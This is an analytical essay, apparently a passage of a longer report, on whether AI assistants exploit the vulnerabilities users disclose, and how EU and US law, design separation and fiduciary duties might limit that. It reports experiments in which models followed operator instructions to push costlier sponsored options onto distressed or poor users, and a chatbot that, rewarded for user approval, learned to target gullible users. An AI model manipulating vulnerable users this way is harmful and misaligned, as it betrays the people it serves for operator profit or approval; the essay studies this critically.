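A commercial goal does not always lead an assistant to target the most vulnerable customers. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* describes a test of 23 models whose instructions favoured sponsored airlines. Eighteen chose a much more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. They recommended it more often to users who seemed to have higher incomes (64.1%) than to others (48.6%). As the blog points out, a richer traveller might reasonably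 prefer a better airline. The test shows that models can follow such instructions, but it does not show that any company's assistant is steering travellers now.

### Whether noticing weakness makes a model exploit it

The results of Williams and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues are relevant to the tendency claim, though neither group tested it directly, by comparing models that differ only in how well they detect vulnerability.

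The replies that the models gave with no operator goal are the most relevant, because no operator can have influenced them. In 13.9% of these replies, the freely available models pushed the option they didn't usually recommend, and some of those pushes relied on what the customer had disclosed. Some of this was probably good advice, since being short of money can be a sound reason to choose the cheaper option, even if the more expensive one suits most people. The judges' labels don't separate such advice from exploitation, and τ subtracts both, so the main results describe only what the operator's goal adds.

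On average, the models targeted the weakness disclosed in "money is extremely tight" but not the one in "I have nobody in my life to talk this through with." A model that can interpret the first statement can surely interpret the second, so noticing a weakness does not seem to be enough to make a model exploit it. If it were, the models would probably have targeted all four weaknesses.

In each of the three families of freely available models, the largest model pushed the operator's goal more often than the smallest, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Because larger models are generally more capable, a supporter of the tendency claim could cite this as evidence that skill leads to exploitation. But a model can push the operator's goal without exploiting the customer, and larger models may simply be better at following instructions. The company models fit the claim less well. GPT models became much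 less willing to push the operator's goal from one generation to the next, though they probably hadn't become worse at understanding customers. The newest Gemini model, however, targeted distress and money troubles strongly.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues comes closest to changing a chatbot's reward while keeping its skill at spotting vulnerability fixed. Before training, the chatbot could presumably recognise a gullible person, and it gave almost everyone sensible advice. It began to target gullible users after the researchers rewarded it for winning users' approval. The training may also have sharpened its ability to spot them, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the result fits Burggraeve's emphasis on what the onlooker already wants.

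The claim is more plausible when applied to businesses. Companies profit from sales and approval, so a model that is good at detecting weakness may usually end up exploiting it, whatever the skill does by itself. The experiments support part of this, since a single sentence from the operator made 12 of 15 models target vulnerable customers. They don't show how many operators would write that sentence, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never acted on it.

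## Whether protection can be kept while exploitation is blocked

An airline whose assistant refuses to push vouchers can switch to a model that will push them. A law can bind the airline whichever model it uses, and the European Union has had a law against using AI to exploit vulnerable people since February 2025. The law leaves companies largely free to notice that someone is vulnerable but forbids some ways of acting on it. If such a law prevented the exploitation and left the help intact, it would refute the claim that the two are inseparable.

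### What the European ban covers

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The ban applies only if the exploitation has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

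The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) explain these conditions with examples. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the best indication of how regulators will read it.

Children and older people qualify by age. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment. A "specific" social or economic situation means belonging to a disadvantaged group, such as people in extreme poverty. The Commission mainly means lasting circumstances, but it accepts that temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness may count. It excludes loneliness on the grounds that anyone can be lonely.

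A system materially distorts someone's behaviour when it has a substantial effect on it, so that she does something she would not otherwise have done. A regulator need not prove that the company intended this, or that the system seriously impaired her ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(a), the neighbouring ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, does require proof of such impairment. The Commission reasons that children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make informed decisions and protect themselves.

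The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, so a loss that most adults could absorb may be significant for someone in poverty. But the effect on each person has to be material, so a company that cost a million people a trivial sum each would probably not breach this ban.

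The guidelines also allow helpful uses of the same information. A bank's software may consider a customer's age or economic situation if the bank designed it to support such customers and it complies with other laws. The Commission contrasts a system that openly analyses customers' emotions to support them better with one that secretly infers their emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Legislators and officials can evidently describe the difference between these uses without forbidding the inference that both rely on.

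### Two customers the ban may miss

The airline customer who says money is extremely tight might not qualify for protection. She may be in a specific economic situation if she is over-indebted or has lost her job, but probably not if she has simply had an expensive month. Distortion is easier to show, since the airline told its assistant to promote the voucher and she would otherwise have taken the refund. The main obstacle is harm, because a regulator would probably have to show that losing $270 led to something worse, such as missing the rent.

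The ban may fail to protect the poor customer because she loses too little. It may also fail to protect the anxious customer with a head injury, whom a model encouraged to rest at home. The possible harm to him is clearly significant, but anxiety about an injury isn't a matter of age, disability or economic situation.

Passing distress falls outside the ban for the same reason. Suppose a man whose partner left him yesterday tells a companion app that he can't stop crying, and the app offers him a premium subscription so he won't be alone tonight. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't apply unless he is a child, elderly or disabled, or belongs to a disadvantaged group. Article 5(1)(a) might, because it protects everyone. But the Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so risks serious harm such as suicidal behaviour, and paying for one month's subscription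 falls far short of that.

Of the four weaknesses in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the ban sometimes covers shortage of money but generally leaves out distress, lack of knowledge and having nobody to talk to. One reason to keep the ban narrow is that almost all advertising appeals to some weakness, and fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. European consumer law covers more of the ordinary cases. It forbids misleading and aggressive selling and, as the Commission points out, does not require significant harm. The airline's reply is more likely to break that law than the AI Act.

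### Emotion recognition at work and in school

Article 5(1)(f) instead forbids an inference and makes exceptions for certain purposes. Employers and educational institutions may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

Whether an employer may lawfully measure its workers' anxiety depends on the purpose. It may not do so to find out how they are coping. According to the Commission, it may measure anxiety if stress would create a specific danger, for example when someone is handling dangerous chemicals, but it may not then use the readings to assess that worker's performance.

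The exceptions are narrow. Medical use means the use of an approved medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer can't use the medical exception to look for burnout or depression, even if it wants to help. The ban therefore gives up some protection to block exploitation. That lends limited support to the inseparability claim, since legislators evidently didn't trust employers to separate the kind use from the unkind one. But according to the Act's preamble, they also doubted that these systems are reliable, because people express emotions so differently.

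The ban also covers less than its wording suggests. The Commission limits it to inferences from biometric data, such as voices, expressions and the way someone types. Inferring an emotion from what a person has written isn't covered, so most of what a text-based chat assistant does is outside the ban. The ban also depends on who is observed. Under Article 5(1)(f), a call centre may not track its employees' anger by their voices, but it may track the anger of customers on the same calls.

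Emotion recognition outside work and education is not forbidden, but the Act classifies it as high-risk and attaches further duties to it.

### The European rules at the end of 2026

Both bans remain in force. The *Digital Omnibus*, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those that recognise emotions, until December 2027. But according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law rolled back nothing already in force and increased the number of bans from eight to ten.

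The additions to the AI Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that the capability alone does not make a system illegal. A company breaks the law if it offers a system for that purpose, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without significant technical changes and the company hasn't added reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. William Fry thinks a company would struggle to meet this standard just by forbidding misuse in its contracts.

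Article 5(1)(b) has no equally detailed test, though under the Commission's guidelines it matters whether a company could have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it. The newer test supports the view that a developer whose model reliably refuses to exploit customers hasn't *supplied* the harmful capacity.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that enforcement is split between the EU's AI Office, which supervises systems built by the company that made the underlying model, and national authorities, which supervise most others. An airline that builds its assistant on another company's model would usually answer to a national authority. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. These concerned the security of general-purpose models, copyright and training data, not the treatment of vulnerable customers.

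A regulator would also need evidence, and detectors that analyze only the conversation make too many mistakes to decide a case. The ban shows that the law can draw a line, but there is not yet evidence that it reduces exploitation.

### American laws on companion chatbots

Several American states have instead required companies to notice certain kinds of vulnerability. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companies that offer AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar protocol and also lets people sue if a violation injures them.

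Both laws rely on companies being able to detect despair in order to protect people, but neither does much to stop companies from using the same information to sell something. California's law also excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't help the airline customer.

Utah's House Bill 452 (2025) comes closer to separating protective uses from exploitative ones. It applies to chatbots that offer something like therapy. The company behind the chatbot may use what a user writes to help them, but not to decide whether to show them an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. The rule protects people in temporary distress as well as those with a lasting condition, and it doesn't require anyone to prove significant harm.

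The law makes an exception for deciding whether to advertise the chatbot itself. This is understandable, since a company has to be able to tell users about its own service. But a more expensive subscription would also be the easiest product to sell to someone who has just said that nobody else listens to him.

### Keeping distress signals away from sales

Engineers can build a similar separation into the software. One system could detect distress and choose a supportive reply, while the systems that select advertisements or measure how long people stay never receive the result.

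This works best when the protective response is simple. The Commission's list of beneficial systems includes those that notice when a driver is drowsy and alert him to rest. If such a device only sounds an alarm and keeps no record, nobody can use its findings to sell him anything. The manufacturer could later start sending the findings to insurers, but it would have to build that connection first. The example shows that a company can provide the helpful use without also providing the harmful one, though it doesn't refute every version of the inseparability claim, because someone else could copy the detection method for a worse purpose.

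The separation would prevent a company from deliberately sending offers to people it had identified as distressed. But sales software could still single out vulnerable people without labelling them, a risk the English gambling case illustrates.

A chat assistant is harder to divide, because one model reads both the customer's message and the operator's instructions. If the assistant is also the seller, her message can't be hidden from the sales system. The airline could have one model give advice without a sales goal and another add a clearly marked offer without seeing the conversation. Few airlines would volunteer to do this, because its purpose is to take away the advantage of a tailored pitch.

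Keeping vulnerability signals from being used to meet engagement targets is even harder, because a model trained on users' approval can learn on its own to single out gullible users.

### Limiting what companies keep

A company can't sell, leak or be forced to hand over a record it has deleted. The expiring assessments that Xu and colleagues propose would therefore hinder exploitation that takes time, such as learning over several months which appeal works on a particular man.

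Deleting the conversations too would make exploitation harder to prove, since a customer who complained six weeks later might find the only record of the assistant's advice gone. The company could keep the conversations for a limited time in an archive that only auditors could open. The sales department would lose access, but the sensitive records would still exist, and the protection would depend on who controlled the archive.

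Deleting assessments doesn't limit what the assistant may do with a disclosure it still has. To do that, Xu and colleagues suggest rules for the assistant's replies. When someone is deciding under pressure, for example, the assistant should point out the alternatives and shouldn't present its recommendation as the caring option. The voucher reply would break both rules. A developer could train a model to follow such rules, although safety training has had mixed results.

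### Registering what operators want

Much of the difficulty in the airline's case comes from instructions that nobody outside the company sees. A regulator could require operators to register their assistants' commercial goals with a public body or the model's developer, so that an inspector wouldn't have to guess from a single conversation whether there had been a goal. If she knew that the airline wanted to sell vouchers, she could send the assistant matched customers, one rich and one poor, and compare the answers.

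Registration would make it riskier to give an assistant a plainly exploitative instruction, but it would do less to deter politely worded ones. An airline could register the goal of "helping customers discover flexible travel credit", which sounds harmless and might produce the same replies. Registration also wouldn't reveal goals that nobody wrote down, such as a tendency to flatter that a model learned from users' ratings.

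Showing customers the registered goal might not help them much either, because disclosing the bank's interest made no difference in the experiment with two funds. A register would therefore be more useful to inspectors than to the public.

### A duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a more general solution in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A *fiduciary* is someone, such as a lawyer or a doctor, who must act in another person's interests because that person has to trust them. Clients reveal a great deal to their lawyers, can't easily check their lawyers' work and would suffer if the lawyers used that knowledge against them. Balkin argues that people have a similar relationship with some online companies, so those companies should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The companies could still make money from users' data,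 but not by betraying the trust that led people to provide it.

A duty of loyalty would cover much that the European ban leaves out. It doesn't depend on the user's age or finances, so it would apply to the man whose partner left him yesterday. It also fits Goodin's view that the more someone depends on you, the more you owe them. Commerce also has a precedent, since the Commission notes that European insurance sellers must already act honestly and in their customers' best interests.

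It would miss companies that never invited trust. Nobody expects a shop assistant to recommend the cheaper shop next door, and an airline could likewise say that its chatbot is a salesperson. A court might reject that defence because the airline's customer thought she was getting advice, but the airline could also rename the assistant.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Unlike most doctors, a company funded by advertising earns its money by selling the attention of the people it serves, so its duty to them would conflict with its business and with its directors' duties to shareholders. Khan and Pozen feared that a vague duty of loyalty would make such companies look trustworthy while changing little, and would distract from reforms of the business itself. A legislator could reply by putting the duty to users first.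 Spelling out what it forbids, such as using a disclosed hardship to promote a worse option, would make the duty less elegant but easier to enforce.

### What developers have said about advertising

Some developers have published rules of this kind for themselves. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets operators restrict what the model does but not turn it against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, the model should not manipulate users against their interests, for example by exploiting their emotions or creating false urgency. This is close to a duty of loyalty, but the company can revise the rule, and publishing it doesn't show that the model follows it.

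Advertising is a harder test. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the advertisements they see, except conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT. It said they would not appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics, or to users it knew or predicted to be under 18.

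A company has to detect that a conversation is about mental health to keep advertisements out of it, and has to guess which users are teenagers to spare them advertisements. Its protective filter therefore produces the information an exploiter would want, and the protection lies in what the company does with that information. This supports the argument that the inference can't be divided into a protective part and an exploitative part, but here the same inference also prevents a sale.

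Filtering advertisements by topic can miss a user's vulnerability. A woman who asks for a cheap laptop and mentions that she is behind on the rent is discussing shopping, so a filter for health or politics would let the advertisements through. If she talks about her mother's death and asks about holidays an hour later, the company can hold back travel advertisements only if it has kept a record of the earlier conversation. Strict limits on storage would make that harder.

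A company could allow advertisements only where a user had plainly started shopping, which would reduce the need to look for distress. It would have to detect shopping instead, but most of its mistakes would only leave out an advertisement. Anthropic went further in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) and promised to keep its assistant free of advertising. That removes one reason to exploit a sad conversation, and nobody has to identify which conversations are sad. But a company that sells subscriptions still gains when a user is too lonely to cancel.

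### Whether limits on purpose last

The most practical objection to all these measures is that companies and governments will weaken them once they become expensive. An earlier draft of California's Senate Bill 243, for example, would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for keeping users engaged, but legislators removed that provision. The final law still requires companies to respond to suicidal users, but it does less to restrict design that might keep those users talking.

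EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, makes the same complaint about the changes to the AI Act in *AI Omnibus deal*. It argues that if legislators reopen a law before it applies, powerful companies can use the delay to weaken the rules they dislike. Among other duties, the EU postponed those for emotion recognition outside work and education.

The same episode also counts against the objection. The law that postponed those duties kept the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities and added two more bans, so pressure on legislators doesn't always weaken protections. Forbidding detection altogether wouldn't avoid the problem, since companies could lobby to weaken that rule too.

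The best reply is to choose limits that are hard to undo quietly. A law that outsiders can enforce is harder for a company to escape than a promise on its own website, which it can quickly rewrite. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities about breaches of the new European bans or go directly to court, so enforcement doesn't depend on the company's good intentions.

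Technical limits can help in the same way. If a carmaker's drowsiness alarm keeps no records, the carmaker has none to sell to an insurer unless someone redesigns the alarm. An airline's assistant is much easier to redirect, because the rule against exploiting customers and the order to sell vouchers may be two sentences in the same instructions.
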